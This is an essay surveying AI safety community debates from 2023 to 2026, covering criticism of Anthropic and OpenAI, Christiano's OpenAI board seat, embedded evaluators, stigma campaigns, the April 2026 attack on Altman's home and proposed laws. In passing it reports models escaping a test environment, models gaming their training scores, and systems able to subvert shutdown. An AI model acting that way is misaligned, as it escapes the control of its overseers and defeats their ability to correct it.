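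Many critics care most about the charge that Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but that charge is harder to establish. The investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern both came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would build strong models for research but release only second-best ones. Samin reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive at another early investor, FTX, had the same impression. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier. Some employees said that holding back had been a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment. Samin produced no written promise, but the fact that three people had the same impression suggests that Amodei was at least careless about a belief that helped him raise money. One commenter thought Anthropic had probably been right to push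 the frontier, but still called its leaders "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would.

Samin's case is weaker where he had to guess at motives or at the contents of unpublished documents. He suspected that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, might be unable to remove the chief executive. The EA Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already asked the company to publish the Trust's terms, but acknowledged that the Trust might be strong. Samin also accused Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047, the Californian safety bill. Anthropic did oppose letting the state enforce safety standards before a disaster, and by Samin's count it won eight of its nine amendments in whole or in part without formally supporting the amended bill. A defender said Anthropic had wanted a weaker bill that was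 more likely to become law, and the lobbying is consistent with either motive. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would sound the alarm if alignment proved hard. Samin doubted that it would, but its call for a slowdown in June 2026 is evidence against him.

Not all of Anthropic's staff answered in detail. Zac, who works on alignment there, wrote that he had non-public information that weighed against Samin's criticisms, that some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him quit. Readers could not check any of this, as one complained. An OpenAI employee was glad that OpenAI had a competitor like Anthropic and found many of the criticisms naive. Someone replied that the two sides really disagreed about the odds of catastrophe. A company that compromises but does good safety research looks like a success if the odds are low, but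 its compromises are unacceptable if they are high.

The company has also played down its debt to effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was no expert on the subject and thought the phrase "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's main funders and now works at Anthropic, and her brother Dario was the 43rd person to sign the movement's best-known giving pledge. An employee who identifies as an effective altruist conceded on the EA Forum that the quotations were misleading in isolation, but thought it hard for anyone to look good when a journalist is looking for damaging remarks. Others noted that the founders had reportedly pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, so effective altruists might get back far more than they gave. One commenter worried that advocates who hope for some of that money may be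 less willing to criticize the company.

### Ngo's account of what went wrong

Richard Ngo, one of Samin's critics, thought Samin had written it more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand the company, and advised people to treat the post as a collection of links. He disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. Nine months later, in August 2026, he published a much broader indictment.

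In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more powerful and justified it as safety work. Their stated aim was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. But almost any project helps safety in some imaginable future, so people could find an argument for whatever they or their employers already wanted to do.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano, Amodei and others developed it for language models at OpenAI, as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't check unaided. The later steps mostly never followed, but the method helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. Another OpenAI team taught a model to browse the web, partly because they thought a model that could look things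 up would be more honest, and much of that project's code went into ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded the sceptical company to take language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

Ngo is especially scornful of the "overhang" argument, which holds that it is safer for developers to go faster now because, if they go slowly, unused computing power will accumulate and cause a dangerous leap later. He remembers hearing Altman make this case in person and believing it until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the overhang Altman had warned about.

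Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo replied that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model over a hundred times larger that was trained on examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, thought this result probably made the small model look better than it was, because OpenAI had trained it to please such raters.

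Ngo says nobody stopped this because the community, himself included, was terrified of criticising powerful people in public and too ready to assume good faith. While writing, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He was horrified to see "how sycophantic my past self was". He also admits that prestige, money and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. His testimony about himself is stronger evidence than his guesses about why other people believed what they did.

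Sam, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge), replied that alignment work had often made AI more profitable and so sped it up, but he was not convinced that it had made things worse overall. He argued that today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, that they reason in text people can read, and that they are of some use in safety research. Ngo put most of this down to luck and thought nobody could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He argued that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, but he did not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

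Sam also admitted to publishing less than before, because some of the work makes models more valuable and publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. This is a small example of a lab's interests limiting what a safety researcher can do for people outside the lab.

The most awkward objection came from Jan, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. In early 2023 his group had seen several ways to make language models more capable, but kept quiet and worked on other things. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo for his integrity in leaving OpenAI. Jan argued that if Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Jan said the same was partly true of the attention Ngo was getting.

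Ngo answered that communities which learn to credit people for steps not taken will do better in the long run, even if they stay small. He agreed that the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him. He thought that he and Kokotajlo had mainly learned at OpenAI how to deal with people acting in bad faith, but that most alignment researchers there had become worse at it. This does not answer Jan's point. If the public listens mainly to former insiders, someone has to become an insider first, and Ngo offers no reliable way to tell beforehand who will keep their judgement.

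### Christiano joins the OpenAI board

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, whose silence Leahy had complained about, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026) and now advises the US government's AI standards centre. To join the board, he agreed to withdraw from all OpenAI matters in his government job and from all model evaluations, so the government lost some of his expertise.

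OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general gives the committee authority to demand safety measures and to halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. Forum readers doubted that this authority would matter much in practice. One thought that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release. Christiano is also only an observer on the company's own board, without a vote. One reader counted nine people, including Altman, who sat on both boards, so a committee that wanted to oppose the company would need support from directors who also oversee the business.

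Christiano wrote on LessWrong that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they could verify.

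Ngo resigned his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety researchers whose strategy he thought Christiano had influenced more than anyone else. He wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with little integrity. He saw the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about what the AI companies were doing.

Another participant doubted that Christiano was still so influential, since he had largely stopped posting after joining the government, and said that in that case he might as well be useful at OpenAI. The participant thought it was fine for some people to give up their freedom to speak out in order to advise a powerful organisation from within, as long as others stayed independent and told the public what they thought. This division of labour is attractive, but it requires people who will stay independent,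 and participants named nobody who matched Christiano's combination of frequent posting, independence and practical alignment research.

Outsiders also need to know what an insider has promised not to say. Readers asked Christiano whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He replied that he had signed the standard one and had never addressed it publicly. He disputed the legal and practical analysis a reader had cited, and said that he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none. One reader who had worried about his willingness to blow the whistle found the explanation pretty reasonable. Even so, people had spent years interpreting his silence about OpenAI without knowing about the agreement.

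The seat has not stopped him from talking about the danger. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He was worried that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. His warning shows that a director does not have to sound reassuring. But it was about how models are trained across the industry, so it is not evidence for or against Ngo's fear that Christiano would not criticise OpenAI itself.

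### Evaluators inside the labs

That autumn both companies tried giving outsiders access without adding them to the staff or the board. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

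OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The delays may matter more than the redactions, because a finding that a model is dangerous is most useful before the company releases the model.

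## Should criticism target leaders such as Sam Altman, or incentives and law?

### Stigma as a brake on AI

Geoffrey Miller wanted the rest of society to stop dealing with the labs at all, rather than try to change them from inside as evaluators and board members do. In May 2023 he entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest on how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence by 2043. He thought most forecasters looked at the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep arriving, when a public backlash could cut off both.

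His mechanism relies on people's habit of treating harmful things as evil to stop them from spreading. Films like *The Terminator* had already made the public wary of AI, and he expected a few vivid harms to turn that wariness into disgust. These harms included mass unemployment among educated professionals, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and killings carried out with AI. Because disgust spreads by association, it would pass from the technology to everyone involved with it. Researchers would lose friends and partners and move into cybersecurity or games. Investors would sell shares in any large company that owned a stigmatized lab, and banks, lawyers and cloud providers would drop AI clients. Laws restricting AI would then be easier to pass, just as horror at mustard gas had helped produce bans on chemical weapons.

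Disgust probably does not shrink an industry this reliably. Miller's examples of businesses that many investors already avoid were weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, and all five still make a lot of money. He also observed that scholars in stigmatized fields such as behavior genetics had become thick-skinned, partly because the sensitive ones had selected themselves out. If stigma had the same effect on AI researchers, the labs would lose their most conscientious people first, as Scott Alexander worried in 2022. Chemical weapons and human cloning fit the theory better, but neither had a large consumer industry behind it.

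A week earlier, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has spent his career on extinction risk, complained that people were already vilifying OpenAI too much. OpenAI was easy to attack because it released products and spoke openly about its plans, so he feared the attacks would teach other companies to be less forthright. He also worried that treating AI leaders badly would spoil honest discussion with them. He remembered many safety advocates being incredibly rude to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and thought their rudeness was partly to blame for the poor quality of LeCun's later opinions on AI risk, though LeCun might have reached those opinions anyway. Even so, Critch had signed the open letter calling for an AI pause, and he wanted the US government to ban Microsoft from training large models.

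### The two Sams

A year later, *A tale of two Sams* (Miller, 2024) compared Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, whose fraud came to light in November 2022. Effective altruists had spent thousands of hours asking how they had missed the signs. Miller thought the evidence that Altman was a "Bad Actor" was at least as strong as the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been before FTX collapsed. He cited OpenAI's boardroom crisis, its use of copyrighted work in training, the collapse of its team for controlling superintelligence, its non-disparagement agreements, and its new synthetic voice, which resembled Scarlett Johansson's. He admitted that he had written hastily and with emotion.

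The two cases differ in ways that matter to the community. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Don't panic* said that, as far as they knew, Altman had never claimed to be an effective altruist. Miller also did not accuse him of anything like the fraud at FTX.

Scott, the first to reply at length, thought Miller had drawn too strong a lesson from FTX. He saw Altman, like Bill Gates and Elon Musk, as a cut-throat businessman. Nobody should trust such people with the fate of the world, he thought, but others could still make deals with them if they watched for betrayal. He advised advocates to keep enough distance that Altman's scandals didn't become theirs, to describe him honestly when asked, and to keep offering advice he might take. If they got a chance to remove him, they should first compare him with the alternatives. Another reader thought that OpenAI was a few scandals away from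 collapse and that Altman's position was shaky, but Altman was still chief executive two years later.

Miller answered that he was willing to stigmatize the whole industry. He conceded that stigma "doesn't do nuance well" and requires people to divide the world into good and bad actors. But he saw no other practical way to slow AI, and he thought advocates might as well take advantage of the fact that Altman had made himself "highly stigmatizable". Miller and Scott were partly arguing about different things. Scott was asking how far to trust Altman, while Miller wanted a person to represent an industry he was trying to discredit, and a fairer portrait of Altman would not have changed that plan.

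Manuel, who respected Miller, feared that effective altruism already appeared to be at war with Altman. He worried that the industry might cut ties with everyone in AI safety, and that advocates would then have brought about the outcome they were trying to prevent. Miller didn't much care whether it did. He wrote that asking OpenAI to pause was about as promising as asking Cargill, which produces 22 percent of American chicken meat, to slow down until it found kinder ways to slaughter chickens. That comparison now looks too bleak, because Anthropic's chief executive asked AI companies to slow down in September 2026.

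Linch shifted the discussion from Altman to institutions and incentives, writing that part of doing good as a society is to shape them so that people don't have to depend on "heroic acts of personal integrity". Linch thought the incentives of an AI company seemed to make it a worse structure for safety than other plausible ones, which would remain true under a more honest chief executive.

### Whether a leader's character matters

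On LessWrong, another commenter called the community's focus on individuals and particular companies "savannah-brained tribalism" and thought it naive to treat Altman as uniquely Machiavellian. When someone asked what was misleading about the account of Altman, the commenter was too busy to elaborate.

The best reply gave practical reasons for caring about individual leaders. Governments may regulate AI companies like technology start-ups if their leaders seem responsible, and like "private citizens building WMDs" if they don't, so officials need to know how hard those leaders are really trying. Researchers who might have helped with alignment tend to join whichever company has the most convincing safety brand, which the commenter thought had once been OpenAI and was now Anthropic. Even if someone finds a good way to make AI safe, it may take time or money, and a leader has to choose to use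 it.

These are good reasons to investigate leaders and publish the findings. They are weaker reasons to call anyone a sociopath, because a regulator or job applicant learns more from evidence of a broken commitment than from a diagnosis. They also don't show that replacing a leader would help much, since a successor would face the same investors and competitors.

### Condemning the work or the person

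In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged advocates to say what they believe "loudly and often". He had found that listeners follow the speaker's cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they treat the belief as shameful.

Miller replied that advocates also needed moral courage. He said they should denounce the people who lead, fund and work for the AI industry as evil, including those doing safety work at the labs, and ostracize them. Later, in his view, advocates should offer them a way back through whistleblowing. He argued that ordinary people judge individuals, not abstract forces, and won't believe that someone is endangering their children if nobody will denounce the culprit.

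One commenter offered a middle position based on a story in the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prayed for the death of some hooligans in his neighborhood, and his wife, Berurya, told him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The commenter argued that advocates may likewise call someone's work or their company's goal evil, but shouldn't call the person evil, because that cuts off conversation and makes it harder for the person to change their mind gradually. Miller said that he did want to polarize people. He thought a decade of open communication between safety experts and developers had failed, and that advocates should use their moral leverage while they still had some.

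Even the commenter who drew the line had trouble keeping to it, and called Altman and three other prominent men evil in the same comment. Participants also disagreed about what "evil" means. A user called Ben had protested outside the labs and supported a stigma on working there, but he reserved the word for people who would do great harm in almost any setting. He worried that someone who applies it wrongly can't just say "oops". Another participant replied that Adolf Eichmann, who organized the logistics of the Holocaust, was evil even though he had apparently been a good husband and father.

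An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, then joined the thread and said they found the Nazi comparison abhorrent. It did not make them want to deal with people who used it, and they doubted that such tactics had worked for PETA, the animal rights group. Ben replied that people in the thread had only been trying to define evil. Someone else said that the comparison with careerists at the labs was an obvious one to make.

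This is one person's reaction to an unusually inflammatory analogy, but a softer version would have had some of the same problems. Several people in the thread believed that lab employees were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, and anyone told that about their job will infer what the speaker thinks of them. The distinction probably holds better for smaller accusations, because an executive can admit that a release was reckless without accepting that they are a monster.

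### Enemies who negotiate

Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy, thinks the community's mistake was having too few enemies. In *How to think about enemies*, he defines enemies as parties with lasting conflicts of interest who don't expect to resolve them soon and so work against each other. His example is Greenpeace, which he assumes most of his readers oppose because it campaigns against nuclear power and carbon trading. He doesn't call Greenpeace evil, and he thinks enemies can follow rules, stay polite and negotiate, though they negotiate more readily with people who have some power.

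In the comments, Alfour applied this to AI, writing that LessWrong "should have had much more enmity toward OpenAI" instead of recommending that people work there on safety. He argued that anyone who had thought of OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use all its research, including what it labeled as safety, to build more powerful systems. As evidence, he cited an old LessWrong thread whose most popular answer told people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI. His opponent replied that recommending a job is different from supporting the company, and that most of the community had mixed or negative feelings about OpenAI.

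They also disagreed about standards of proof. The opponent wanted anyone who damages an organization's reputation to cite sources as a journalist would, and complained that Alfour had relied on one letter to Congress, which more than 600 groups had signed. Alfour thought demanding more rigor for criticism than for praise makes everyone look better than they are. The opponent would accept harsher criticism of OpenAI if critics could substantiate it, and reasonably expected well-sourced criticism to do more damage.

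Critch returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. He proposed that promoting enmity leads to conflict and then catastrophe, because people or machines that expect to have to destroy each other are less likely to look for a deal. Someone can promote enmity without lying, by choosing how often and where to mention it.

He illustrated this with a speaker, Alice, and two hostile groups:

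| Degree | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| None | Asked privately whether the groups' leaders hate each other, she says she isn't sure |
| Minimal | She once tells an unconnected colleague that they do |
| Weak | She tells a few colleagues who have links to the groups |
| Moderate | She says in a meeting with both groups that each wants to destroy the other |
| Strong | She tells one leader, in a prominent public post, that the other wants to destroy him |

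Critch's real example was a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted this was true, but was more troubled that hardly anyone had asked whether setting military leaders against AI developers was helpful.

Several readers objected that hostility is often one-sided. If a company already treats the public as an obstacle, warning people may protect them, and one reader added that a threat of retaliation can bring the company to negotiate. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but thought Yudkowsky had been stirring up hostility on both sides. Another reader, after rereading the post, thought Yudkowsky was warning political leaders in general. Even if so, people who feel attacked become harder to persuade and may retaliate more strongly.

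The objection about truthfulness is harder for Critch to answer. One reader thought Altman and Dario Amodei were plainly more hostile to each other than ordinary competitors. Policymakers hold summits and draw up plans on the assumption that the two can cooperate, so keeping quiet about their hostility could lead to plans that fail. The reader also feared that people who adjust what they say for any purpose besides the truth will lose others' trust. Critch had acknowledged that the benefits of open discussion might outweigh the harm, but he gave no way to judge when they do.

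Critch and Alfour disagree partly about what "enemy" means. Critch takes enemies to be people who have mostly given up on mutually beneficial deals, whereas Alfour expects to make deals with enemies. They also disagree about whether declaring someone an enemy makes a settlement more likely, and neither offers more than examples as evidence.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a month after Critch's post, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set fire to an outside gate, according to CP24's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Less than an hour later he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted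 Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). An FBI affidavit described an "anti-AI" document that he had written and was carrying, Reuters' *Man charged after Molotov cocktail attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports. He allegedly admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him, according to Local News Matters (2026).

Global News' *Attempted murder charge laid in attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that someone fired a shot at the house that Sunday, in a second attack, and that police arrested two people. But OpenAI's spokesperson told Fox News that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, so it is poor evidence of hostility to AI.

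In a post on the night of the first attack, Altman connected it with rhetoric, mentioning an "incendiary" article about him and writing that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted his choice of words. He also accepted that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, and asked everyone to de-escalate.

In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought the article was accurate but probably irrelevant. He guessed that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new AI model, had prompted the attack. As he understood it, the suspect had no formal role in PauseAI but had posted 34 messages on its chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether anything the suspect read there had influenced him or whether he had joined because he already held such views. PauseAI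 condemned the attack, and Mowshowitz refused to hold the group responsible for everyone who had used its server.

He nevertheless told advocates to stop calling people "evil" or "murderers" and saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves. They could still say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that is a claim about cause and effect. He was just as angry with people who used the attack to silence such claims, including someone at the White House. He quoted Soares, who rejected the idea that believing in extinction commits a person to violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

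One reader told Mowshowitz that he belittled opponents himself, and that people can be to blame for foreseeable harm they didn't intend, as drunk drivers are. But investigators can trace a crash to the driver, and nobody has traced this attack to anything an advocate wrote. Even without such a link, a small chance of encouraging an attacker is reason enough to drop a word that achieves little. Miller would reply that "evil" achieves a great deal, though he too had ruled out violence in 2023, arguing that activists who use it almost always lose their moral advantage.

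### Changing what the labs gain and lose

Targeting incentives still means putting pressure on labs. In a LessWrong argument over responsible scaling policies, one commenter complained that campaigners were using Amodei's statements about extinction against him and so giving lab leaders a reason to say less. Another answered that leaders owe the public the truth, whatever the consequences for themselves. A former Google engineer quoted his old team's motto, "hope is not a strategy", and argued that outside advocates should arrange for labs to benefit from behaving well. On that view, campaigners who attack Amodei's policies should also credit him for his candor.

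Scorecards can criticize particular labs and also change their incentives. AI Lab Watch's ratings let readers compare a company with its rivals, and the company can gain by improving. A low score hurts a lab only if recruits, customers or officials act on it, so a scorecard's influence depends as much on its audience as on its criteria.

Animal welfare campaigns also use threats. The EA Forum user who wanted to support lawsuits against AI companies noted that activists document a company's failings, draft a binding commitment for it, and increase the pressure. These tactics suit demands that one lab can meet alone, such as letting in evaluators or releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements. A lab that fears being overtaken is much less likely to agree to stop training larger models.

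A law can bind all the competitors in a country at once. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system capable of catastrophic harm. The bill would still let companies keep building more powerful models.

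Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, by proposing to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set up rules and a review process. The penalties listed in his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* are a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

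An OpenAI employee had objected in 2025 that a call to prohibit superintelligence was too vague to turn into law and would drive development into secrecy. The bill is more specific. It covers systems that surpass human intelligence, a criterion that is still vague, but it also covers systems that can subvert a shutdown command, which inspectors could test for. The agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, though it could only monitor those it knew about. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, which would be the hardest part to achieve.

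The bill also shows that a campaign for new laws can target individuals. A prison sentence changes a chief executive's incentives more directly than an insult would. When Sanders announced the bill, he attacked a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which is close to the language Critch warned about.

Legislation doesn't avoid the problem of untrustworthy leaders either. When Scott asked Miller whether politicians were any less shady than Altman, Miller agreed that governments have their own vested interests and bad actors. It wasn't clear to him that regulation was morally superior to stigma. Linch thought that policy at least has more checks and balances, and Miller agreed, calling political institutions one of the few tools for holding corporate power accountable. But a commenter on Critch's post feared that the Trump administration would want the most powerful AI for itself. The head of a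 cabinet-level agency would normally answer to the president, so the checks Linch relied on would have to come from Congress and the courts.
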